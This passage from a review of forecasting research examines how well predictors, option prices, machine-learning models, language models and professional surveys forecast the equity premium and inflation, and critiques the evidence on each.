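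The gain has not lasted. Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, found no predictive ability in recent decades, whether they averaged the forecasts or condensed the many predictors in other ways. An important reason is that the errors of the individual forecasts have become more correlated, so averaging cancels less of the error.

Results look better at longer horizons. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Han Feng and colleagues tested averages of thirteen one-predictor forecasts from January 2007 to August 2019. The equal-weighted average was less accurate than the historical average one month ahead but more accurate at horizons of three months to two years. A version that gives more weight to models with smaller recent errors had an R² of −0.27% at one month, 5.00% at three months and 56.57% at two years. The two-year figure is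 less impressive than it looks because the test contains only about six separate two-year periods, one of which includes the 2008 crash. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the forecasts became noticeably less accurate overall.

### Forecasts from option prices

An option on the S&P 500 gives its owner the right to buy or sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike. Options cost more when investors expect large moves, so option prices at many strikes imply a variance for the coming return. *What is the expected return on the market?* (Martin, 2017) uses this variance to forecast the equity premium.

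Let R be one plus the market's return and R_f one plus the bill rate. Let m again be the value of an extra dollar, as in Ross's ceiling on predictability. Market prices then satisfy E(mR) = R_f, and the variance implied by options is

Var*(R) = E(mR²) − R_f²

By the definition of a covariance, E(mR²) equals cov(mR, R) + E(mR) E(R). Substituting this and rearranging gives

E(R) − R_f = [Var*(R) − cov(mR, R)] / R_f

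The left-hand side is the equity premium. Martin assumes the covariance is zero or negative. For an investor who holds the whole market and has a risk aversion of 1, m is proportional to 1/R, so mR is constant and the covariance is zero. For a more cautious investor, m falls faster as R rises, and the covariance is negative. Under Martin's assumption, the premium is at least Var*(R) / R_f. If options imply a volatility of 20% over the next year, the variance is 0.04 and the premium is at least about 4%.

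This lower bound averaged about 5% and rose above 20% at the height of the 2008 crisis, which requires an implied volatility of around 45%. Martin argues that the bound is close to the premium itself, so investors can use it as a forecast without estimating anything. Martin regressed later returns on the bound and could not reject an intercept of zero and a slope of one.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the standard option data start only in 1996. When Guo and Wachter regressed monthly returns on Martin's index, with data up to August 2023, the slope had a t-statistic of 0.62, so they could not reject a slope of zero either. With an estimated slope, the forecast had an out-of-sample R² of −3.17% in a test that started after ten years of data. The case for the option forecast therefore depends on accepting the slope that Martin derived from theory. Lof found that the predictability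 largely disappears when an average of past volatility replaces the option index, which is some evidence that option prices contain information beyond recent volatility.

Two studies from 2026 re-examine the method. *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026) measures the implied variance in a new way and still cannot reject a slope of one. However, the way the variance is measured can change the forecast considerably. On November 24, 2008, the new method put the VIX, a closely related volatility index, at 64.3%, compared with 55.1% by a standard approximation. The squares of these figures are 41% and 30%, so a similar difference in Martin's index would change the annualized forecast by about eleven percentage points.

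Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, estimate m from option prices and use it to calculate the premium. They report more accurate out-of-sample forecasts than Martin's bound, though their method requires estimating several coefficients. Their data also raise a doubt about Martin's assumption. Thirty-day options that pay only if the market rises by more than about one standard deviation lost 37% on average, which suggests that investors value extra money in booms more than simple theory implies. If m rises with R in booms, the covariance is less likely to be negative.

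### How much is a small R² worth?

Campbell and Thompson answer this with an investor who chooses how much to hold in stocks and how much in bills. The investor wants a high average return and a low variance, and maximizes

average return − (γ/2) × variance

where γ is risk aversion. The best share to hold in stocks is the expected premium divided by γ times the variance of returns.

Let the premium in the next period be μ + x + ε, where μ is its long-run average, x is the part that a predictor reveals (zero on average) and ε is a surprise. An investor who ignores the predictor always holds μ / [γ(σₓ² + σ_ε²)] in stocks. Multiplying this share by μ gives the average excess return on the portfolio:

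without the predictor: S² / γ

Here S is the Sharpe ratio of stocks, μ / √(σₓ² + σ_ε²). An investor who sees x holds (μ + x) / (γσ_ε²) in stocks, which is more than usual when x is positive and less when it is negative. The average excess return is then (μ² + σₓ²) / (γσ_ε²), or

with the predictor: (S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)]

When R² and S² are both small, the gain is about R²/γ, or about R²/S² as a proportion of what the investor earned without the forecast. Whether an R² is large or small therefore depends on how it compares with the squared Sharpe ratio, S².

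In monthly data since 1871, the Sharpe ratio of stocks was 0.108, which squared is 1.2%. Forecasts based on ten-year average earnings relative to price had a monthly R² of 0.43% with both of Campbell and Thompson's rules. Using them would have raised the investor's average excess return by 0.43 / 1.2, or 36%. With a risk aversion of 3, this is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Roughly half of that compensates for extra risk, so the investor should be willing to pay a fee of about 0.9% a year for the forecast.

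The same comparison shows when an R² is implausibly high. Feng and colleagues report a monthly R² of up to 5.41% for a method that blends equal weights with estimated ones. That is 4.5 times the squared Sharpe ratio, so an investor could have multiplied the average excess return by more than five. Campbell and Thompson think investors should suspect that such regressions are spurious.

### Would market timing have paid?

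Welch and Goyal concluded that their models would not have helped an investor time the market profitably. Campbell and Thompson disagreed, and calculated the gains for an investor with a risk aversion of 3 who estimates volatility from the last five years. They kept the share in stocks between 0% and 150%, so the investor could not bet against stocks and could borrow at most half of the portfolio's value. The table shows the results for monthly forecasts from ten-year average earnings relative to price. The gain is the annual fee the investor would pay to use the forecast instead of the historical average.

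| Period | R², ordinary regression | R², fixed coefficients | Gain, ordinary regression | Gain, fixed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1956 | 0.56% | 1.33% | 0.53% | 1.89% |
| 1956–1980 | 0.80% | 0.51% | 0.75% | −0.04% |
| 1980–2005 | −1.06% | 0.01% | −2.73% | 0.46% |

The results partly support both sides. As Welch and Goyal found, an investor who relied on the ordinary regression after 1980 would have done much worse than with the historical average. The fixed-coefficient forecast avoided that loss and produced a modest gain. The table also shows that a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, since a forecast with an R² of 0.51% was worth nothing in one period and one with an R² of 0.01% was worth almost half a percent a year in another.

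Johannes, Korteweg and Polson, in *Sequential learning, predictability, and optimal portfolio returns*, blame the poor results on the usual test's assumptions that volatility never changes and that the estimated slope is exactly right. In their version, the investor updates beliefs about the slope and volatility each month and allows for the remaining uncertainty in both. If expected volatility doubles, this investor cuts the share in stocks to about a quarter of its previous level. The investor also learns less about the slope from turbulent months, when returns are mostly noise.

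Over almost eighty years, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 who assumed a constant premium and constant volatility did as well as if they had earned a riskless 4.77% a year. Predicting both the premium and volatility raised this to 6.85%, and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.089 to 0.155. Predicting volatility alone made no significant difference, nor did allowing for uncertainty about the slope while assuming constant volatility. The best results used a dividend yield that includes share repurchases and new share issues. Researchers introduced this measure only in 2007, so an investor in the 1930s is unlikely to have chosen it. The gains were smaller with the ordinary dividend yield, but Johannes and colleagues still found them statistically strong.

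### Trading on the direction alone

Suppose a model forecasts a premium three points above the historical average, and stocks then beat that average by one point. The model's squared error is 4 and the average's is 1, so the model is less accurate by this measure. But an investor who bought extra stocks because of the forecast made money. Guo and Wachter argue that this explains how most of the 46 predictors could fail the usual test and still be useful.

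Guo and Wachter build a "forecast-agnostic" portfolio for each predictor. Every month, the portfolio's position in stocks is proportional to the gap between the predictor and its own past average. If this strategy has lost money so far, they reverse the position. They use past returns to scale the position to a volatility of 5% a month, and limit it to three times the investor's capital in either direction. They measure success by alpha, the average return that remains after subtracting what the portfolio earned from its overall exposure to the market.

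The average alpha since 1926 was 0.161% a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57. Of the 46 predictors, 31 had a positive alpha, though only six had a t-statistic above 2. Simulations suggest that this test detects weak relations better than out-of-sample R² does. When all 46 simulated predictors predicted returns about as strongly as the real ones seem to, the average R² was typically −0.22%, but the average alpha was positive in at least 95% of the simulations.

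Using the size of the estimated slope did not help. It leads to the largest bets early in the record, when the estimate is least certain. In real data, portfolios sized by the forecast added almost nothing to the forecast-agnostic ones (a t-statistic of 0.22). In simulations, an investor needed about twenty times as much data before the size of the slope became useful.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov had reached a more pessimistic conclusion partly because they asked whether a timing strategy earned more than stocks. Guo and Wachter ask whether adding the strategy to stocks improves the whole portfolio, which is more relevant to someone who already holds the market. But researchers chose these predictors for their past success, so the fairest evidence comes from outside the original samples. Alpha averaged 0.315% a month before the original samples began, which is hard to explain by chance, and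 0.007% a month after they ended. The later estimate is imprecise enough that the true alpha could be as high as about 0.09% a month, but Guo and Wachter advise against trading on published predictors.

### Costs, borrowing and risk aversion

The gains Campbell and Thompson report are before trading costs. An investor who moves 20% of the portfolio between stocks and bills each month, at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, would pay 0.24% a year, about half of the 0.46% gain for 1980–2005. A slow-moving predictor such as average earnings relative to price should need less trading than that, but trading on one that changes direction every month could easily cost more than it earns.

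Limits on borrowing also reduce the gains. When the historical average already puts an investor at the 150% limit, a higher forecast from a predictor does not change the investor's position. An investor who cannot bet against stocks gains nothing from replacing negative forecasts with zero, because the best position is zero in both cases. This replacement can therefore improve a model's R² without changing what the investor earns.

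The choice of risk aversion, γ, has the largest effect on the published figures, since the gain without limits is about R²/γ. The forecast worth 1.7 points of extra return a year at a risk aversion of 3 is worth 5.2 points at 1 and about 0.5 at 10. Similarly, adding Guo and Wachter's combined portfolio was worth 0.38% a month at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.06% at 6. The larger gain required holding, on average, 196% of the investor's capital in stocks and another 289% in the timing portfolio, which few lenders would allow.

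## Machine learning with many predictors

Averaging many small regressions limits the damage from noisy coefficients but discards most of the information in the predictors. Machine-learning methods instead put all the predictors into one model and control the noise within it. They have beaten the random-walk forecast of inflation in several tests, mostly at long horizons or after 2020. For stock returns, economists still disagree about whether the best-known success involves any learning.

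### Shrinkage and random forests

Shrinkage means making coefficients smaller than least squares would. Ridge regression, the simplest version, picks the slopes that minimize

Σ (yₜ₊₁ − α − Σ βₖ xₖ,ₜ)² + λ Σ βₖ²

where y is inflation or the equity premium. If λ is zero, this is least squares. If λ is huge, every slope is close to zero and the forecast is the historical average. A variant called LASSO penalizes the absolute size of the slopes, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the model with many values of λ on one part of the past and keep the value that forecasts another part best. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a real-time study of the 2021 inflation surge with about 128 monthly American series, searches over 500 values.

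Take again the ten unrelated predictors that each explain 0.05% of the variance of monthly returns, with 600 months of data. A least-squares regression on all ten had an expected out-of-sample R² of −1.17%, and the average of ten small regressions had 0.08%. Now multiply each least-squares slope by a fraction c. The expected gain from each predictor is

(2c − c²) × 0.05% − c² × 0.17%

Averaging is the case c = 0.1. The best value is c = 0.23, which gives a total R² of 0.12%. If the same predictive power were spread over 100 predictors, the best c would be 0.03 and the total R² would fall to 0.015%. With the right amount of shrinkage, extra weak predictors add very little but don't make the forecast worse than the average in expectation. However, the forecaster also has to estimate that amount.

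A random forest instead combines regression trees. A regression tree sorts past months into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation was above 4% and then whether unemployment was below 5%. Its forecast is the average outcome in the current month's group. One tree's forecast is very noisy, so a forest averages the forecasts of hundreds. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the data, with a random subset of the predictors available at each question. The forest in *Forecasting in the Fog* has 200 trees, with at most four questions in a row and at least five months in each final group. Adding a useless predictor doesn't add a coefficient to estimate, since the trees can mostly leave it out. Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it grows small ones in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

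Trees have two weaknesses that matter for forecasting inflation. The first is that a tree with four questions in a row has at most 16 groups, so it can only approximate a straight line with 16 flat steps. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes a familiar result in which a random forest with a large set of predictors loses badly to an autoregression with four lags. The forest uses its limited data to approximate a relation that one coefficient would capture. The second weakness is that a forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it can never be higher than the highest inflation in its training data.

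### The random forest's first success

For years, economists had little success forecasting inflation with large sets of predictors. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019) reported in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* that machine-learning models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than the standard benchmarks for American inflation, and that the random forest beat every other model. They attributed its performance to how it selects variables and to possible non-linear relations between inflation and past data. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021 and became the usual starting point for later work.

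Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the test and confirmed the main results on the original data. They also extended the American sample from January 2016 to October 2022, added Canada and the United Kingdom, and tried many more methods. Other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, lists the outcome as mixed. These results support machine learning in general more than the random forest in particular.

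However, a forecaster in 2016 needed to know which method to use, and the best choice keeps changing with later evidence. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models using four sets of inputs, including Google search data, before and after March 2020. No model was consistently the best, although tree-based models did well under some conditions.

### Real-time and revised data

Most of these tests use revised data. *Forecasting in the Fog* measures how much that matters by simulating forecasts of American consumer price inflation from 2007 onwards, once with the figures as first published and once with today's figures. The nine predictors are current inflation and two lags, unemployment and its gap from a five-year average, payrolls, GDP, PCE inflation and the difference between long and short interest rates. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

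| Model | 3 months, real-time | 6 months, real-time | 12 months, real-time | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Least squares, all nine predictors | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 1.45 |

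No model beat the random walk three months ahead. Most models beat it twelve months ahead, where the random walk is the same as the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. The least-squares regression had an RMSE 17% below the random walk's on revised data, but it was slightly worse than the random walk on real-time data. The elastic net lost about 60% of its advantage when real-time data replaced revised data. None of the differences between forecasts from real-time and revised data is statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the usual practice of testing on revised data is not very misleading.

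The choice of data also changed which predictors most affected the forest's forecasts. The paper calculates how far each predictor moved the three-month forecast on average. With revised data, PCE inflation had the largest effect, at 0.78 points. With real-time data, its effect was 0.04 points, and current consumer price inflation had the largest, at 0.83 points.

The paper behind these real-time figures reports revisions to annual PCE inflation with a standard deviation of 3.2 points and a maximum of 11.1, far larger than any revisions seen in the published rate. Statistical agencies change the base year of the index from time to time, and dividing an index on the new base by one on the old base would produce jumps of this size. If that happened here, the models in the real-time tests used a corrupted predictor, and part of the apparent loss of accuracy from using real-time data comes from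 an error in preparing it.

Gradient boosting appears to do best, with an out-of-sample R² against the random walk of 51% at six months and 63% at twelve, but these figures are suspiciously high for a method that lost to the random walk at three months. A forecaster in June 2021 knows inflation only up to about that month, so the latest usable example for training a twelve-month model pairs data for June 2020 with inflation in June 2021. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test kept to this limit. If it didn't, the models were trained on outcomes that forecasters couldn't yet have known, which would help the most flexible models most. Even if the results are taken at face value, the evidence that gradient boosting beats the Phillips curve is weak, with p-values of 10% at six months and 22% at twelve.

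The paper also examines the peak of the surge, when annual inflation reached 8.98%. Three months earlier, the random walk had forecast 8.56%, which was 0.42 points too low and the smallest error of any model. Gradient boosting was 1.07 points too low and the random forest 1.69. The forest had almost no months of such high inflation to average over. (The paper dates the peak to March 2022, but 8.56% was the inflation rate in March, so these must be forecasts made with March data for June.) The random walk was close because inflation had already risen, but this was a modest success, since it had missed most of the rise.

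### Individual prices in the United Kingdom

Machine learning's clearest success comes from a test against a strong benchmark. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the price records from which British statisticians calculate the consumer price index, around 90,000 a month from 1996 to 2024. For each of 11 spending categories, they record the share of prices that did not change, the average change among those that did, and nine points in the distribution of those changes. Twelve months of these statistics give 11 × 11 × 12 = 1,452 predictors, but the model trains on only 120 months of data at a time.

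They use gradient boosting to forecast monthly inflation at every horizon from 1 to 24 months. The candidate benchmark models use only past inflation and include the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast and the trend-and-noise model with a fixed θ. At each date, the benchmark is whichever candidate has been most accurate over the last 48 months. They tune the boosted trees in the same way, so neither forecast benefits from hindsight.

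In 2015–2019 the model with individual prices was less accurate than the one-variable model at all 24 horizons. In 2020–2024 it was more accurate at 23 of them, with a mean absolute error up to about 40% lower at long horizons. Neither model predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. The improvement came in 2023 and 2024, when the one-variable model forecast that inflation would stay high and the model with individual prices forecast a gradual decline. By the end of the sample, as inflation stabilized, the one-variable model was again more accurate.

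A forecaster in 2019 would have had every reason to drop the losing model. Chen and colleagues therefore combine three forecasts: the one based on individual prices, one from boosted trees with 36 economic and financial series, and the one-variable model. They update the weight w on each forecast as its errors come in:

new w ∝ [(1 − α) w + α/3] × exp(−η × absolute error)

with α = 0.02 and η = 0.5. If one forecast's error is 0.4 points smaller than another's, its weight relative to the other rises by a factor of e^0.2, or 22%. The α term gives each forecast a small share every month, so one that has done badly for years can recover quickly when conditions change.

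Before 2020 the combination was about as accurate as the one-variable model, with an average gap of 1.2%. After 2020 it was better at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average. Most of this gain was possible without the individual prices. Adding them to a combination of the other two forecasts reduced the error by only 2.9% on average after 2020, though that improvement is highly significant (p = 0.001). The useful information came from the size of price changes. The share of prices that changed added essentially nothing, which is a little surprising because firms in the euro area changed prices much more often during the surge.

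### When the benchmark fails

A model can look good because its benchmark has started to forecast badly. Goulet Coulombe warns of this for unemployment and industrial production after the pandemic, when the autoregression broke down. A model that merely avoids the worst mistakes then gets a favorable ratio. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the British results, where part of the gain came from the one-variable model's failure to forecast the decline.

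Goulet Coulombe's own results for inflation are less uniform. The table gives RMSE relative to an autoregression with four lags, for quarterly American consumer price inflation one, two and four quarters ahead. Kernel ridge regression forecasts with a weighted sum of past outcomes, giving more weight to quarters that resemble the present. LGB+, Goulet Coulombe's new method, is a version of boosting that can add either a small tree or a straight line at each step. TabPFN is a pretrained neural network for tables of data.

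| Model | 2007–2019: 1 / 2 / 4 quarters | 2021–early 2025: 1 / 2 / 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.90 | 1.18 / 1.16 / 1.22 |
| Boosted trees | 1.06 / 1.01 / 0.87 | 1.58 / 1.16 / 1.25 |
| LGB+ | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.03 / 1.02 / 1.18 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.03 / 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.70 / 0.76 |
| TabPFN | 1.02 / 0.95 / 1.12 | 1.16 / 0.92 / 1.01 |

The random forest beat the autoregression at every horizon before the pandemic and lost to it at every horizon afterwards. Kernel ridge regression was unremarkable before 2020, so its record gave forecasters no reason to choose it, but afterwards its errors were up to 30% smaller than the autoregression's. The later period has only 17 quarters, about four separate years, and the comparison doesn't include a random walk.

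Montes-Galdón's results for 2021–2023 show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The same test that compared UC-SV with simpler forecasts also included a neural network that estimates trend inflation from 122 American indicators. The network's errors in forecasting inflation over the next twelve months were 24% to 26% below the random walk's and 15% to 18% below those of UC-SV. But they were 4% to 7% above those of an autoregression with twelve monthly lags, which uses only past inflation. The test used revised data, which should have given the network an advantage over the autoregression.

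The network forecast the rise in inflation better than the fall. It learned a strong link between a tight labor market and later inflation from the 2021 data. It therefore still forecast about 8% in the third quarter of 2022, when inflation was about to fall much further, and only later estimates gave employment less weight. A flexible model can adapt quickly to a new relation but keep applying it after it has ended.

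Outside the rich countries, *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* reports what looks like a large gain from random forests four quarters ahead, with an RMSE of 0.89 points against 1.74 for the random walk. One quarter ahead, the random walk had the lowest RMSE, 0.94 against 1.05 for the best forest. Forecasts normally get worse as the horizon lengthens, so it is odd that the forest was more accurate at four quarters than at one. The longer forecasts may have used some information from within the year. A second comparison in the paper supports this suspicion, because a forest that forecasts four quarters ahead directly has an RMSE of 1.81, no better than an autoregression's 1.80.

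### Return models with thousands of parameters

Earlier large regressions forecast the equity premium very poorly. Welch and Goyal's regression on all predictors had an out-of-sample R² of −139%. Jacquier and colleagues explain the general pattern by splitting a trading strategy's profit into three parts: the profit from using the true coefficients, the effect of misestimating them, and the effect of fitting past noise. The third part adds to profits in a back-test but has an expected value of zero on new data, and it grows with the number of signals. Their calculation assumes least squares, and they note that shrinkage would reduce the loss.

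Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou went much further in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). They argued that the best model of the market return may have far more parameters than there are observations. They took 15 standard predictors, mostly from Welch and Goyal, and turned them into as many as 12,000 new ones, called random features:

sin(γ ωᵢ′x) and cos(γ ωᵢ′x)

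Here x is the list of predictors, ωᵢ is a list of random numbers, and γ sets how quickly the waves oscillate. Each feature is an arbitrary wavy function of the predictors, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relation. They then estimated the weights by ridge regression, using only twelve months of returns at a time in their main test.

With 12 observations and 12 features, least squares fits the past perfectly, but its forecasts vary wildly. But with thousands of features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the past perfectly, and a small ridge penalty selects one with small weights, whose forecasts vary much less. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou proved that, under their assumptions and with the right penalty, adding features raises the expected performance of a timing strategy. More features let the model approximate the unknown true relation more closely, and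 shrinkage limits the effect of noise.

They judged the forecasts mainly by the performance of a trading strategy that held stocks in proportion to the forecast. As with Guo and Wachter's portfolios, such a strategy can make money even if its forecasts have a negative R². In American data going back to the 1920s, strategies based on the largest models timed the market better than those based on small ones, and earned significantly more than their exposure to the market would explain. The strategy reduced its stock holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

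### Is it only momentum?

Stefan Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) accepts that the strategy made money but gives a different reason. A ridge forecast is always a weighted sum of the returns in the training data. With thousands of random features and a heavy penalty, the weight on the return that followed past month s is roughly proportional to

exp(−γ² dₛ² / 2)

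where dₛ is the distance between the predictors in month s and the predictors today. This is the same idea as kernel ridge regression: months that resemble the present count for more. But valuation ratios and interest rates move slowly, so within a window of twelve months the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The forecast is then an average of the past year's returns with extra weight on recent months. That is a momentum rule, which buys stocks after they have risen.

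Suppose that γ is 2 and that the squared distance grows by 0.1 for each month further back. The weights then fall from 0.82 on the latest month to 0.09 on the oldest, and they add up to 4.1. The predictors move faster when markets are volatile. If the squared distance grows by 0.4 a month, the weights add up to only 0.8, so the same past returns lead to a position one fifth as large. The strategy therefore also cuts its positions in volatile markets, whether or not doing so has been profitable in the past.

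Nagel tested this with artificial data in which returns tend to reverse, so a fall usually follows a rise. A method that learns from returns should bet on reversals. The random-feature model instead produced the same momentum strategy as before and lost money. Nagel argues that the original strategy succeeded because momentum with volatility timing happened to work in past US data.

Daniel Buncic pointed out in 2025 that the regressions have no constant, so heavy shrinkage pulls their forecasts towards zero instead of the historical average. This handicaps the smaller models. With a constant and a more common way of combining the results, Buncic found that simple models did at least as well as complex ones. In the same year, Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi showed that noise in the predictors can limit or remove the benefit of adding features.

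In *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud defended the general theory against its critics. They have a fair point, since the theorem doesn't depend on twelve-month windows, and the original paper also tested windows of five and ten years. The forecast is a weighted average of past returns, but this isn't an objection in itself because the same is true of every least-squares forecast. The problem is that, with a short window and a heavy penalty, the weights form a momentum rule whether or not momentum works.

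Nagel's explanation of the twelve-month result seems more convincing, because a year of returns with a standard deviation of about 18% contains almost no information about how 15 predictors relate to the premium, whatever the method. The proper benchmarks for such a model are the historical average and a momentum rule with volatility timing. The random-feature results for short windows don't establish whether very large models trained on several decades of data beat both.

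### Language models that may remember the answer

Large language models offer another way to use a lot of information. A forecaster can describe the economy on a certain date, or paste in the news, and ask for a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici asked Google's PaLM model to forecast inflation as of dates in 2019–2023, using only the information available at each date. PaLM's forecasts had lower squared errors than those of professional forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons.

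They rightly called these forecasts "in-sample". A language model learns by predicting the next words in a large collection of text. If the collection includes articles from 2023, it contains many statements that American inflation peaked at about 9% in June 2022, and training adjusts the model to reproduce them. Asking the model to forecast 2022 from the viewpoint of 2021 doesn't remove this information. In an ordinary replay, the researcher can delete the later rows from the data, but two years of news are hard to remove from a trained model.

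In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu tested how well a language model could recall economic and financial data. It could recall many figures exactly for dates before its training data ended, but not for dates after. Telling the model to ignore information from after the forecast date did not reliably help, and neither did removing names and dates, since it could often infer them from the context. They argue that accuracy in the period before the training data ended can't show whether a model is forecasting or remembering, because both would produce the same answers.

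One remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date, as Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu did for a series of models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). These models used news to predict the next day's returns on individual stocks about as well as a much larger model with no such limit, so the larger model's memory of later events seems to have contributed little, at least in that task. A model can judge the tone of a headline without knowing what happened next, but it may have stored the answer to a question about inflation in 2022.

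The other remedy is to wait for data from after the model's training period. Lopez-Lira and Tang tested ChatGPT on headlines from after its training data ended and found that it could still predict which stocks would do well the next day, though the profits declined as more investors adopted such models. This is evidence of real skill at sorting stocks, but not at forecasting the equity premium. Testing forecasts of the whole market this way would take a very long time, since even a true predictor can easily lose to the historical average for a decade.

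Forecasts of annual inflation are hardly easier to test. For a language model trained on text through December 2024, only about two non-overlapping twelve-month forecasts can be checked by the end of 2026, and by then its developers will have replaced it with a model trained on newer text.

Pretrained models for numerical data can have the same problem if their training data include public economic series. TabPFN avoids it because its developers trained it on artificial tables instead of historical data. Its results in Goulet Coulombe's test were ordinary. It beat the autoregression only when forecasting two quarters ahead, by 5% before the pandemic and by 8% afterwards.

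## Forecasts published before the outcome: surveys and central banks

Forecasts recorded before the outcome are more reliable evidence than forecasts reconstructed later, because they cannot use later news or be adjusted to fit the result. A researcher testing a model on past data can keep changing it until it works. Many recorded forecasts exist for inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected American forecasts every quarter since 1968, and the European Central Bank started a similar survey in 1999. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, put the American panel at about 40 people. Most of them run a mathematical model and then adjust its forecast by judgment.

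Hindsight can still affect these comparisons somewhat. Researchers choose which survey, price index and years to report, and they usually calculate the benchmark afterwards, so they may pick a version that happened to do well.

### Surveys against models

In *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) compared three surveys with 30 models based on past inflation, economic activity or bond yields. The Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Livingston survey, which polls economists every June and December, cover professionals, while the Michigan survey covers consumers. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points, of forecasts of inflation over the following year, from late 1985 to 2002. The figures are calculated from published ratios. The ARMA model forecasts from the latest quarter's inflation and the latest forecast error.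 The two rows marked "best" show whichever model turned out to be most accurate for each index.

| Forecast | Consumer prices | Core consumer prices | PCE prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkeson-Ohanian | 1.18 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| ARMA | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Best Phillips curve | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Best bond-yield model | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
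| Livingston survey | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Michigan survey of consumers | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

For consumer price inflation, the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an RMSE 25% lower than the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, and even consumers' forecasts had one 13% lower. The best Phillips curve kept changing, but a forecaster could have known at the time to trust the Survey of Professional Forecasters. At the end of every quarter from late 1995 to late 2001, it had the best record so far for consumer prices, whether or not food and energy were included.

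The surveys did worse than the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast for PCE inflation, partly because they ask about consumer price inflation, which was about half a point higher on average. But even after Ang and colleagues corrected the professionals' forecasts for past bias, the RMSE was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. From 1995 to 2002, the professionals' advantage for consumer price inflation fell to 13%, and for core consumer price inflation the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters but not the Livingston survey.

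Surveys had not always done well. Only the Livingston survey goes back far enough to check. Its RMSE was 2.32 points from 1960 to 1985, 5% above the ARMA model's, but from 1986 to 2002 it was 21% below the ARMA model's.

### A no-change forecast that matched the professionals

Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir (2010), in *Predicting Inflation*, scored professional forecasters' median forecast of consumer price inflation in single quarters from 1995 to early 2010. They found that a no-change forecast was just as accurate beyond the current quarter. The table shows the mean absolute error, in percentage points at an annual rate. The third row is from Tsyplakov's *Comment on “Predicting Inflation”* (2012), which added a version of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast to the comparison.

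| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | 4 quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Median of the last 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Average of the last 4 quarters | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Latest quarter | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The no-change forecast that matched the professionals' accuracy was the median of five years of inflation, which is a good forecast if inflation fluctuates around a fixed level. This median is closer to the historical average used for stocks than to a random walk. Both random walks in the table were less accurate than the professionals at every horizon, as was the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast in the earlier study.

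The five-year median suited these years because inflation had no lasting trend. It also muted outliers such as the last quarter of 2008, when prices fell at an annual rate of 9.2%. A forecaster who relied on the latest quarter would have projected that fall into 2009. In the 1970s the same median would have lagged far behind inflation. Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir found that the length of the window made little difference, but they proposed this benchmark after seeing how inflation had behaved.

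Forecasting single quarters also makes good and bad forecasters look more alike. Suppose that quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that one forecaster misjudges the trend by 0.5 points and another by 0.9. For a single quarter, their RMSEs are 2.06 and 2.19, so the better forecaster's is 6% lower. For the average of four quarters, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1 point and the RMSEs are 1.12 and 1.35, so the better forecaster's is 17% lower.

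The professionals did worst when Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir treated the panel as a probability forecast, with equal weight on each expert's number. They used a score that can be written as

average distance of the forecasts from the outcome − ½ × average distance of the forecasts from each other

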